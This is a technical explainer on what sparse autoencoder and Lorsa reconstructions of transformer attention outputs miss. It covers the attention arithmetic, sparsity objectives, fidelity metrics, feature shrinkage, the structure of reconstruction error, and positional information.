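# What Sparse Reconstructions of Attention Outputs Miss

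## Attention outputs and their sparse reconstruction

Sparse reconstruction of attention outputs is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their results. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Attention layers and MLP layers both read from the residual stream and add to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP layers work on each token separately.

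The vector that an attention layer adds is hard to interpret because its individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore approximate it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, hoping that each direction has one recognisable meaning. The approximation always misses part of the vector, so an account of the layer that uses only the dictionary's directions leaves out whatever that part contains.

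### From queries and keys to the attention output

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every token by three learned matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value for that token. To compute what a given token receives, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every earlier token and with its own key. It divides these scores by √d_h, where d_h is the length of the query vector, and applies a softmax: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. With one row per token,

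A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_h), Z = AV.

An attention head's query and key computation (the QK circuit) determines which positions it attends to, and its value and output computation (the OV circuit) determines what information it moves from them.

As an example, we follow the third of three tokens through a layer with two heads. To keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, each query, key and value is a single number, so √d_h = 1. Real heads often use vectors of 64 or 128 numbers.

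In head 1 the third token's query is 1 and the three keys are 2, 1 and 0. The scores are therefore 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing by the total of 11.11 gives the pattern 0.665, 0.245, 0.090. If the three values are 3, −1 and 0, the head produces

0.665 × 3 + 0.245 × (−1) + 0.090 × 0 = 1.75.

In head 2 the query is 0, so every score is 0 and each token gets a weight of one third. With values 1, 2 and 0, the head outputs 1.00.

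Placed side by side, these results form the concatenated head outputs, z = (1.75, 1.00). One step remains. The layer multiplies z by an output matrix W_O, in which each head has its own rows. Let head 1's row be (2, 0) and head 2's row be (0, 0.1). Then

z W_O = 1.75 × (2, 0) + 1.00 × (0, 0.1) = (3.5, 0.1),

and this vector, the attention output, is what the layer adds to the residual stream at the third token. The scores and the patterns go no further. They affect the rest of the model only through the weighted sums they produced.

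### The decomposition and its error term

The standard tool for the sparse sum is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on z and wrote each activation as

z = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b + ε.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and the set of directions is the dictionary. The coefficient fᵢ gives the strength of direction i on this token. It is never negative and is zero for nearly all i. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every token, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the attention output that the other terms don't capture. A feature is a direction together with its activations fᵢ. An encoder computes the activations in one step, f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

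For most layers of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model of about 100 million parameters, Kissane and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 directions, with an average of roughly 20 or fewer active per token. They found features including one active in texts about pets and another active where "board" should come next because it had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They joined the heads' outputs and trained one SAE on them, instead of one per head, so that a feature spread over several heads could still appear as one direction.

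A dictionary this large could reconstruct z perfectly with no limit on the number of directions used, but the result would explain nothing. Training therefore has to impose sparsity, and the two common ways of doing so have different side effects.

The L1 method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Writing x for the activation and x̂ for its reconstruction, training minimises

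‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where λ sets the price of activity. The fixed length of the directions matters here. Without it the SAE could halve every fᵢ, double every dᵢ and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.

The TopK method trains on squared error alone, with no penalty. The encoder computes all the activations, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the SAEs in *Llama Scope* this way with K = 50. After training, they replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, chosen so that K features are active on average. A strong feature then no longer drops out merely because 50 others on the same token are stronger.

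*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used a third rule, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. Its penalty depends on how many features are active, regardless of how strongly they activate.

### Three measures of quality

L0 measures sparsity. It is the average number of features active on a token:

L0 = E‖f(x)‖₀.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how far the reconstruction lies from the original, relative to a baseline that always predicts the average activation x̄:

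FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖².

An FVU of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of one means it is no better than always predicting the mean. Some published figures use a different denominator. He and colleagues define "explained variance" as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², with no mean subtracted, which makes a dictionary look better wherever activations share a large constant part. If the variance is 1, the squared length of the mean is 3 and the squared error is 0.2, the FVU is 20%, but the uncentred formula gives 5% unexplained.

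Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's predictions. Researchers run the model three times: untouched, with the reconstruction inserted in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero. If CE stands for the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss), then

loss recovered = 1 − (CE_reconstruction − CE_original) / (CE_zero − CE_original).

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.1, and deleting the layer raises it to 3.5. The reconstruction has then recovered 80% of the loss added by deletion. If a reconstruction of the residual stream also raises the loss by 0.1, but deleting the whole stream raises it to 10, the score is 98.6%. Kissane et al. point out this weakness and advise others to report the raw losses too. They also concede that setting the output to zero may be too harsh a baseline. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both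 report the raw increase in loss.

All loss-based scores average over tokens. If the model needs a piece of information on only one token in ten thousand, a reconstruction can therefore lose it entirely and score almost the same.

### Before or after the output matrix

The large public collections of SAEs are trained at different points in the layer. Gemma Scope follows Kissane and colleagues and trains on z, while Llama Scope trains on the attention output. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, also trains on z.

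| Collection | Model | Trained on | Sparsity rule | Dictionary sizes at this site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | z | L1 penalty | 24,576 (49,152 in two layers) |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | z | JumpReLU, penalty on the number active | about 16,000 to 131,000 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | attention output | TopK, later a threshold | about 32,000 and 128,000 |
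| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | z | JumpReLU, penalty for missing a target L0 | about 16,000 to 256,000 |

Kissane and colleagues treat the choice as mostly one of convenience. They expect the same features at either site because the attention output is a linear function of z, but z makes it easier to estimate how much each head contributes to a feature. Each direction dᵢ in z-space splits into one slice per head, and the length of a slice, divided by the summed lengths of all the slices, indicates that head's contribution. The attention output is the sum of the heads' contributions, so its decoder directions can't be split by head in this way.

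The argument from linearity is sound as far as directions go: if z contains fᵢdᵢ, the attention output contains fᵢdᵢW_O. But training minimises the squared length of an error, and multiplication by W_O changes lengths. An error ε in z reaches the residual stream as εW_O, with squared length

‖εW_O‖² = ε W_O W_Oᵀ εᵀ.

This is proportional to ‖ε‖² for every possible error only if W_O stretches all directions equally. In the toy layer it does not. An error of 0.2 in head 1's entry of z becomes an error of 0.4 in the output, while the same error in head 2's entry becomes 0.02. Either error adds 0.04 to the loss of an SAE trained on z. If the SAE were trained on the attention output instead, the errors would add 0.16 and 0.0004, a ratio of 400, and representing head 2 would barely reduce the loss.

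Real output matrices are uneven too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, split the variance of the attention output along any direction e into two factors:

Var(Oe) = Var(Zv̂) × ‖v‖², where v = W_O e and v̂ is v scaled to length one.

The two factors are how much the head outputs vary along v̂ and how much the output matrix magnifies them. Working mainly on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the matrix concentrates z in fewer directions than z already occupied. Their measure of effective rank counts dimensions according to how evenly the activations spread over them. By this measure, attention outputs fill about 60% of the available space, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They recovered over 99% of the loss by keeping only the leading 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions.

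An SAE trained on z is penalised in full for errors in directions that hardly reach the residual stream. One trained on the attention output is penalised according to the size of the errors when they reach the residual stream, which looks like the better choice for anyone who cares about the effect on the rest of the model. That size is still a proxy for the effect, since later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a few of their SAEs with an added loss term for how far the reconstruction shifts the model's predicted probabilities. The Gemma models add a complication, because a normalisation step rescales the vector between the output matrix and the residual stream.

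For these reasons, FVU measured on z and FVU measured on the attention output are different quantities, even for the same layer of the same model.

### What a limited dictionary keeps

Two budgets constrain a sparse reconstruction: the number of directions in the dictionary and the number active on any one token. Each excludes a different kind of feature. The derivation is short under one simplifying assumption, that the model's true features are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. Write the activation as x = Σ aᵢdᵢ, where aᵢ is the true strength of feature i on this token. With orthogonal directions of length one, and with the offset b set aside, the squared error splits into separate terms:

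‖x − x̂‖² = Σ (aᵢ − fᵢ)².

**The dictionary-size limit.** Suppose feature i is active on a share pᵢ of tokens and its mean squared strength when active is sᵢ². If the dictionary has no entry for it, the reconstruction loses aᵢ² whenever the feature is active, which costs on average

pᵢ × sᵢ².

That is what an entry for the feature is worth. A dictionary with room for M features does best by taking the M with the highest worth. (The offset b can absorb a missing feature's average, which lowers the cost a little. For rare features the correction is negligible.)

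A feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in ten is worth 0.1. A feature ten times as strong that is active on one token in ten thousand is worth 100/10,000 = 0.01, so it loses its place to the weaker, more common one. To match the common feature, the rare one would have to be about 32 times as strong. Squaring favours strong features, but frequencies can differ by so many orders of magnitude that rare features usually lose their place anyway.

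Competition for entries may be tougher than this, because one feature can take up several. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. In toy experiments with a circular feature, SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by tiling the circle with more and more directions, each active on only a small part of it. If SAEs do the same in language models, they may give a common feature a tenth entry before giving a rare feature its first.

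**The per-token limit.** Now suppose the dictionary has an entry for every feature, but only k can be active at once. The error on a given token is the sum of aᵢ² over the features left out, so keeping the k strongest minimises it, regardless of how often each feature occurs. A feature that occurs on half of all tokens, but always alongside k stronger ones, is never kept. Even if its pᵢsᵢ² is large, an entry for it does not reduce the error, because an entry helps only on tokens where its feature is among the k strongest.

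Adding entries can loosen this limit only indirectly. If two features often occur together, a larger dictionary can store their sum as a single direction and use one slot instead of two. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty pushes wide SAEs towards such compositions. These improve the reconstruction but make it less true that each direction means one thing.

Penalties impose the same kind of cut-off. With a penalty of λ for each active feature, keeping a feature adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so the feature is kept only if its strength a exceeds √λ. The L1 penalty also has a cut-off, and it distorts the features that are kept.

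### Why L1 activations shrink

Under the orthogonality assumption the L1 objective separates into one small problem per feature, which is to choose f ≥ 0 so as to minimise

(a − f)² + λf.

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

f = a − λ/2.

If a is below λ/2, this would be negative, and the best permitted choice is f = 0. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every surviving activation and sets the weaker ones to zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from the ML Alignment Theory Scholars training programme, derives the same result with slightly different scaling.

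If three features are active on a token, with strengths 3, 2 and 0.4, and λ = 1, the L1 solution is 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Its squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.66, or 5% of the activation's squared length of 13.16, and the reconstruction is only about 80% as long as the original. TopK with K = 2 keeps 3 and 2 exactly and drops only the weakest feature, for an error of 0.16, or 1.2%. With K = 1 it would also drop the feature of strength 2, and the error would rise to 4.16. TopK causes no shrinkage here because, once it has chosen the active set, its objective doesn't penalize the size of f.

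*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines shrinkage as the systematic underestimation of feature activations and attributes it to the L1 penalty. To correct it, they use an encoder that computes which features are active separately from how strong they are. In a residual-stream comparison by He and colleagues, TopK cut L0 from around 150 to 50 with no loss of fidelity. They suggest that TopK did better because it causes less shrinkage and removes weakly active features.

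*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* estimates how much of a real reconstruction error comes from shrinkage, though it uses the residual stream of a very small model, Pythia-70m, rather than an attention layer. In five of the model's six layers, shrinkage left the L1 reconstructions at an average of 84% to 89% of the originals' length. Yet rescaling each feature, with the scales trained without the L1 penalty, reduced squared error by only 6%, and retraining the directions as well brought the reduction to 9%. Most of the error had some other source. Part of it may come from features that the penalty had already set to zero, which rescaling cannot restore.

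The same experiments test the orthogonal model, with mixed results. Weak features needed proportionally more rescaling than strong ones, as the formula implies (a correlation of −0.71 with log strength). But more common features also needed more rescaling (a correlation of 0.79), although the formula implies that frequency should make no difference.

Some failure of this sort is to be expected, since the dictionary directions can't all be orthogonal. The attention output of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be mutually orthogonal, and its smaller dictionary has eight times as many. Near-orthogonality is easier to achieve. When He and colleagues placed as many random directions as the smaller dictionary has in 4,096 dimensions, no two had a cosine similarity above 0.09 (zero would be a right angle). Learned directions are less spread out. In a cluster of 36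 related features in the residual stream, even the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28.

Where features overlap, the loss is less clear-cut than the derivation suggests, because a feature with no entry of its own does not have to vanish into ε. Kissane and colleagues suggest that it may instead appear as a combination of many learned features, which would make the error smaller and the meanings of those features less clear. The two limits are best read as a guide to which features are at risk, with dictionary size affecting rare features and the budget per token affecting weak ones.

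### Failed reconstruction and absent information

Both limits concern information that the activation contains. If a dictionary for the toy layer has no direction for head 2, it reconstructs z = (1.75, 1.00) as (1.75, 0). The missing 1.00 remains in ε, where a researcher can inspect it, and a better dictionary could recover it.

Head 1's attention pattern, however, cannot be determined from z. Its weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and with values of 3, −1 and 0 they gave 1.75. Weights of 0.584, 0 and 0.416 also give 1.75, so z is the same even though the second token gets no attention instead of about a quarter. A dictionary trained on z therefore cannot distinguish the two patterns, even if it reconstructs z exactly. Kissane and colleagues accordingly list the QK circuits that compute attention patterns among the things their method leaves unexplained. In a real model, z rarely loses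 this much information about the pattern, because values are long vectors that carry information about their source tokens. It may then strongly indicate where a head attended.

Information can also be present at one site and absent at another. Head 2's contribution is 1.00 in z but 0.1 in the attention output. If its row of W_O were zero, the contribution would still be present in z but absent from the output, so its absence from an SAE's reconstruction of the output would not be an error.

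We can distinguish a failed reconstruction from absent information by running the same test on the original activation x and its reconstruction x̂. If a simple classifier can recover a fact from x but not from x̂, the dictionary has lost it. If the classifier also fails on x, the fact may be absent, or it may be present in a form too complicated for that classifier to recover.

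## How large the error is and whether it has structure

Kissane and colleagues published L0 and loss recovered for every layer of GPT-2 Small, which makes their SAEs, trained on z, a convenient baseline:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| Loss recovered | 99% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 83% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 89% |

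Kissane and colleagues' SAE for layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a model about twenty times larger, recovered 75% using 90 features per token. They call the accuracy of their SAEs reasonable, though far from perfect.

Later releases cover many more layers and models but include few comparable numbers. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report that FVU is roughly the same for attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs, and that the raw increase in loss is consistently higher for the residual stream. The larger loss increase is expected, because replacing the whole stream disturbs the model more than replacing one layer's contribution to it. Their published trade-off curves are for the residual stream of the 1B model, so readers who want the attention figures have to compute them from the released weights.

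Llama Scope 2, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers attention with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a replacement layer with thousands of heads. Only a few heads are active on each token, and each head writes one direction. The release page, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, lists modules for Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 heads and 64 active, but gives no reconstruction error. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Lorsa, does report error. In its comparison of ways to initialise the query and key weights, Lorsa left 11.2% to 12.4% of the variance of the attention output unexplained. SAEs trained on the same layers generally left less, because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to predict that vector from the layer's input.

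### What loss recovered hides

Each percentage in the table uses the deletion of its own layer as the baseline, and the model needs some layers more than others. The percentages therefore don't show that the reconstruction is nearly perfect at layer 0 or worst at layer 8.

Suppose deleting layer A raises the model's loss by 2.0 and deleting layer B raises it by 0.2. If an SAE recovers 85% of the increase at each layer, the loss is still 0.30 above the original at layer A and 0.03 above it at layer B. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises by 35% in the first case and 3% in the second.

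So we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the 99% at layer 0 comes from an excellent reconstruction or from a layer that the model can't do without. For the same reason, the 75% in Gemma-2B and the 82% at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small can't be compared directly.

The score also stops separating good dictionaries from mediocre ones near the top of its range. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares seven SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Loss recovered was between 0.988 and 0.997 for all seven, but their scores for avoiding feature absorption ranged from 0.729 to 0.902. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. However, these SAEs had 1,400 to 2,000 features active on a token, which makes high loss recovered easy to achieve. With about 20 active features,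 loss recovered can still vary, as the GPT-2 table shows.

A further weakness is that the loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Say the original model gives that token 0.5 and gives two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. If inserting the reconstruction swaps the alternatives, the loss on this token does not change at all, yet the model now expects something different. KL divergence does register the swap. It compares the two whole distributions,

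KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities before and after the replacement, and here it comes to 0.4 log 4 + 0.1 log ¼ ≈ 0.42.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures reconstruction with FVU and other metrics, and separately measures replacement with KL divergence and how often the model's top prediction stays the same. Transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, reach a lower KL divergence than SAEs on MLP outputs at a similar FVU. An error's effect therefore depends on its size and also on its direction, which a single fidelity score doesn't measure.

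### Predicting the error from the activation

The error ε = x − x̂ is always predictable from x in principle, because x̂ depends only on x. Testing whether a *linear* function of x can predict it is informative because a linear function cannot imitate the encoder's thresholds.

In the toy layer from the previous section, a missing dictionary direction produces an error that is linear in z, while a faulty encoder produces one that is at least partly nonlinear. If the dictionary has no direction for head 2, the error always equals that head's entry in z, so a linear map that keeps this entry and discards the other predicts the error exactly. If the dictionary has the direction but the encoder ignores activations below 1.2, entries of 0.5 and 1.0 produce errors of 0.5 and 1.0, but an entry of 1.5 produces no error, and no linear map fits all three.

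In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) applied this test to residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and measured R², the share of variance that the regression predicts, on the rest.

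They first predicted only the squared length of the error from the full activation. R² was mostly between 70% and 95%, with lower values in the first few and last few layers. The activation's length, the number of active features, and the model's loss on the token were each much worse predictors. The token's identity did better than the full activation only in the earliest layers.

Missing features would explain this result. If they are orthogonal and have strengths aᵢ, the squared error is Σ aᵢ². A linear probe can compute Σ cᵢaᵢ for any weights cᵢ. When a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ, setting cᵢ = sᵢ gives its contribution to the squared error exactly, because aᵢ² = sᵢaᵢ in both states. A feature that is sometimes on at strength 2 and sometimes at 4 would need a weight of 2 in one case and 4 in the other, so the fit gets worse. We would therefore see a high R² if the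 error consisted largely of missing features with fairly steady strengths. A high R² doesn't prove this, since anything that grows along some direction of the activation would also help the probe.

Predicting the whole error vector is harder. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, with lower values for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active features. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation, which suggests that the regression was not only undoing shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the regression had only corrected for this, the predicted error would have pointed the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1.

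They then split the error into a linear part, which the regression predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't, and compared the two for an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where both parts were about equally large. A new SAE trained on the linear part did modestly better than one trained on the nonlinear part, with an FVU of 0.54 against 0.59 and features that scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is no less harmful than the linear one.

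Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part of the error consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned, plus a dense component that a sparse sum can't capture, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear part. They tested this on artificial activations built from known SAE features. Their estimate of the dense component correlated with the noise they added to the activations (0.98), and their estimate of the introduced error correlated with the noise they added to the reconstructions (0.90). When they built the artificial activations from random directions, the method did not work as expected, so the split relies on the assumption that real features resemble the ones SAEs find.

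Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that the nonlinear part comes from the SAE. They kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for good activations on each token, using the same number of features. Total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the SAE does introduce this error, the cause seems to be the directions it has learned more than how it chooses among them.

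These percentages don't carry over to attention outputs. The residual stream is the sum of what all earlier layers added, while an attention output is one layer's contribution and, as Wang and colleagues found, occupies fewer dimensions. The attention dictionary also explains little of the error in the residual stream. When Engels and colleagues tried to predict that error from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into the stream, including the attention layer, each reconstruction predicted at most about 10% of it.

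### Comparison with random errors of equal size

Another way to look for structure is to compare how much the SAE's error disturbs the model with how much a random error of the same length does. Wes Gurnee did this in 2024 on GPT-2 Small, using 2 million tokens, and called the SAE's errors pathological. For the residual stream, inserting the SAE's reconstruction produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as inserting a random point at the same distance from the original. The whole distribution had shifted, so the higher average was not driven by a few extreme tokens. The gap also stayed above twofold when Gurnee altered only one token, so it did not depend on errors accumulating across the text.

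For SAEs trained on z the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the SAE's error did slightly less damage than a random one. More of the remaining gap also came from a change in length. A random vector in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the activation, so adding it makes the activation longer. For example, a random error of length 4 increases the length of an activation from 10 to √(100 + 16) ≈ 10.8. SAE errors tend to be perpendicular to the reconstruction instead, which makes the reconstruction shorter than the original activation. An SAE error of length 4 would give a reconstruction of length √(100 − 16) ≈ 9.2.

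A more basic problem with the comparison is that a uniformly random direction is a very weak baseline. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and most of a random error lies along directions to which the model has little reason to be sensitive. At z, for example, the output matrix W_O shrinks some directions almost to zero before they reach the residual stream. An error along directions of ordinary, meaningful variation would therefore change the model's output more than a random error of the same size, without being pathological in any interesting sense.

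Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replied along these lines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They found that the KL divergence from SAE errors is no longer pathologically high when compared with an improved baseline. Heimersheim's earlier experiments had pushed each activation towards another one. Lee (2024) explains that this was a flaw, because the direction then involves subtracting the original activation. This partly erases the original activation, which makes the baseline too harsh. The replacement, which Lee calls "cov-random mixture", does not use the original activation.

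The reply rebuts the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are noise. If an SAE's error does about as much damage as a realistic change to the activation, and much more than a uniformly random vector, then it lies largely in directions that the model uses. For attention outputs, even this is uncertain, because a ratio between 0.9 and 1.7 leaves little effect to explain after controlling for the error's length.

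### Lorsa and SAE errors on the same layer

The most direct evidence about attention outputs comes from an appendix to the Lorsa paper, where He, Wang and colleagues compared where SAEs and Lorsa modules for the same attention layers fail. This is a better test than comparing two SAEs because Lorsa has no SAE encoder. It works from the layer's input and computes its own attention patterns. If both fail in the same way, the quirks of one encoder are unlikely to be the reason.

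They compared the errors of Lorsa and the SAEs in three ways. Across the layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, the FVUs of Lorsa and the SAEs rose and fell together, with Lorsa's generally higher. Within layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M, they plotted the lengths of both errors on 64 tokens and found that the two errors tended to be large on the same tokens. For the same three layers, they also plotted a distribution of cosine similarities over about 10,000 tokens. The appendix describes this last plot as comparing the lengths of the errors, but the plot's caption and the main text treat it as comparing their directions. They probably compared directions, because a cosine similarity computed token by token only makes sense for directions.

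They describe the correlations as non-trivial and plot them but give no coefficients. The strength of the correlations matters because some agreement would appear even if the two methods had nothing interesting in common.

The agreement by layer is the weakest of the three, because some layers are harder to compress, and any method that approximates them with a few components, sparse or not, is likely to do worse there.

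The agreement by token has a similar weakness, because both errors may simply grow with the activation's length. If both methods always miss 30% of that length, both errors have length 3 on a token where the activation has length 10, and length 6 where it has length 20. The errors then correlate perfectly, even if the two methods miss entirely different things. Dividing each error by the length of its activation would remove this effect. Engels and colleagues found that activation length predicted error size poorly in the residual stream, which makes this less of a concern, but attention outputs may behave differently.

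Agreement in direction is the most telling, though even here the right baseline is not zero. Suppose that each error is perpendicular to its own reconstruction, as least-squares training encourages. Then

ε · x = ε · (x̂ + ε) = ‖ε‖²,

so the cosine similarity between the error and the activation is ‖ε‖/‖x‖. If the error makes up 12% of the squared length, this is √0.12 ≈ 0.35. Two errors that each lean towards x by this much, and are otherwise unrelated, will have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12. Unrelated directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, by contrast, rarely have a similarity above 0.1. A typical value of 0.1 or 0.2 would therefore be weak evidence that the two methods miss the same content, and a value of 0.5 would be strong evidence.

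### Missing features or shared training choices

He, Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the agreement. Sparse dictionaries may be generally mismatched with the way the model represents information, or both methods may poorly capture extremely rare features and nonlinear or dense components. But the agreement could also reflect how they built the two methods. Lorsa limits its active heads in the same way as a TopK SAE limits its active features, and both minimise squared error on the same layer's output.

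Shared training choices and shared missing features can both explain the error that two methods have in common. As the previous section showed, squared error and a sparsity limit tend to leave out rare and weak features, so two methods that use both should miss many of the same ones. Those would still be real features of the attention output. The missing-features explanation would be wrong if the shared error contained no sparse features, only a dense or nonlinear remainder that no choice of dictionary entries could capture.

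*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) is some evidence that a good part of the error is learnable. It compares SAEs trained on a single domain with Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At every level of sparsity, the specialised SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance and recovered more of the loss. Neither kind showed much shrinkage, so shrinkage can't account for the difference. The most likely explanation is that a dictionary that doesn't have to cover every domain can use its entries for features that a general one leaves out. Text from one domain may also just be easier to reconstruct for an SAE trained on it. The result is evidence about dictionaries in general more than about attention outputs.

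He, Wang and colleagues found that most of their attention SAE features and Lorsa heads never became active, despite a search for better training settings, whereas well-configured SAEs of the same size on MLP outputs or the residual stream have few dead features. If most entries in a dictionary are unused, a feature is missing because training failed to assign it one of them, not because more valuable features filled the dictionary. Some of the error that Lorsa and the SAEs share could therefore come from a difficulty in training on attention outputs. Better optimisation would then remove that error without a larger dictionary.

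Varying the training choices one at a time would help tell these apart. If Lorsa and SAE errors still point in the same direction when the two methods use different sparsity rules and training text, the cause is more likely to lie in the attention output itself. Running Engels and colleagues' regression on the shared part of the error would then indicate how much of it looks like missing directions.

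## Position in the text and long contexts

A token's "position" can mean its absolute position (its index in the text), its distance from another token, usually one that a head attends to, or its order relative to a particular word, such as coming after "and". In "After John and Mary went to the store", "Mary" is the fourth word, is two words after "John", and comes after "and". Adding "Yesterday" at the front makes "Mary" the fifth word but doesn't change its distance from "John" or its order relative to "and".

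These facts reach an attention output by different routes, so a dictionary can miss one fact and capture another. The routes depend on how the model represents position.

### How position enters the output

GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token itself, before the first layer. The residual stream at position i therefore starts as e(xᵢ) + pᵢ. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the resulting query:

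qᵢ = e(xᵢ)W_Q + pᵢW_Q.

If we ignore normalisation, values in the first layer split the same way. The output of a head that puts weights aⱼ on the available tokens then includes Σ aⱼpⱼW_V, a weighted average of position vectors. So in a model like GPT-2, the output can contain the absolute positions of the attended tokens as added directions, which a dictionary could learn like any others.

Rotary embeddings, the usual choice in open models today, group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. They add nothing to the residual stream. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. For example, if a query pair and a key pair both start as (1, 0) and rotate by 0.1 radians per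 position, their dot product is cos(0.1 × distance). For tokens five apart it is 0.88, whether they are at positions 10 and 5 or at 1,005 and 1,000.

Rotary models don't rotate the values, so position affects a head's output only by changing the attention weights. If a head always attends one token back, its output identifies the previous token but doesn't encode how far back that token is. If the weights fall off with distance, a token contributes less the further back it lies. But a contribution of a given size could come from a nearby token that matches the query poorly or from a distant one that matches it well. The output therefore lacks some of the information about distance, so no dictionary could recover it.

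A head must respond to content to capture order relations. In "John and Mary … John", a head at the second "John" can attend to the token after the first "John", which is "and", and write a direction meaning roughly "this name came before 'and'". Such a direction is either present or absent, which suits a sparse dictionary well.

### Absolute position as a magnitude

Absolute position can enter a rotary model too, through the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask allows a layer's output to depend on the order of the other tokens, which would be impossible with neither a mask nor positional encodings. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work that successfully trained causal models without positional encodings.

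The simplest case is a head whose scores are all equal. At the nth token, the softmax gives every available token a weight of 1/n. Suppose the first token's value has length 1 along some direction u, and no other token's value has any component along u. The head's output then has a component of 1/n along u, which is 0.5 at the second token, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.01 at the hundredth. So z encodes absolute position as a magnitude that changes smoothly.

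A dictionary can represent this with one feature that points along u and has strength 1/n. The feature would be active on every token and incur the sparsity penalty each time, mostly for a tiny improvement in reconstruction. If the penalty per active feature is λ = 0.0025, the feature is active only where its strength exceeds √λ = 0.05, which is on the first 19 tokens. Leaving it inactive after that adds little error, because positions from 20 onwards account for just 3% of the sum of 1/n² over a text of 1,024 tokens. Provided that little else varies along u, the output z still distinguishes token 50 from token 500 (0.02 against 0.002), but the reconstruction does not.

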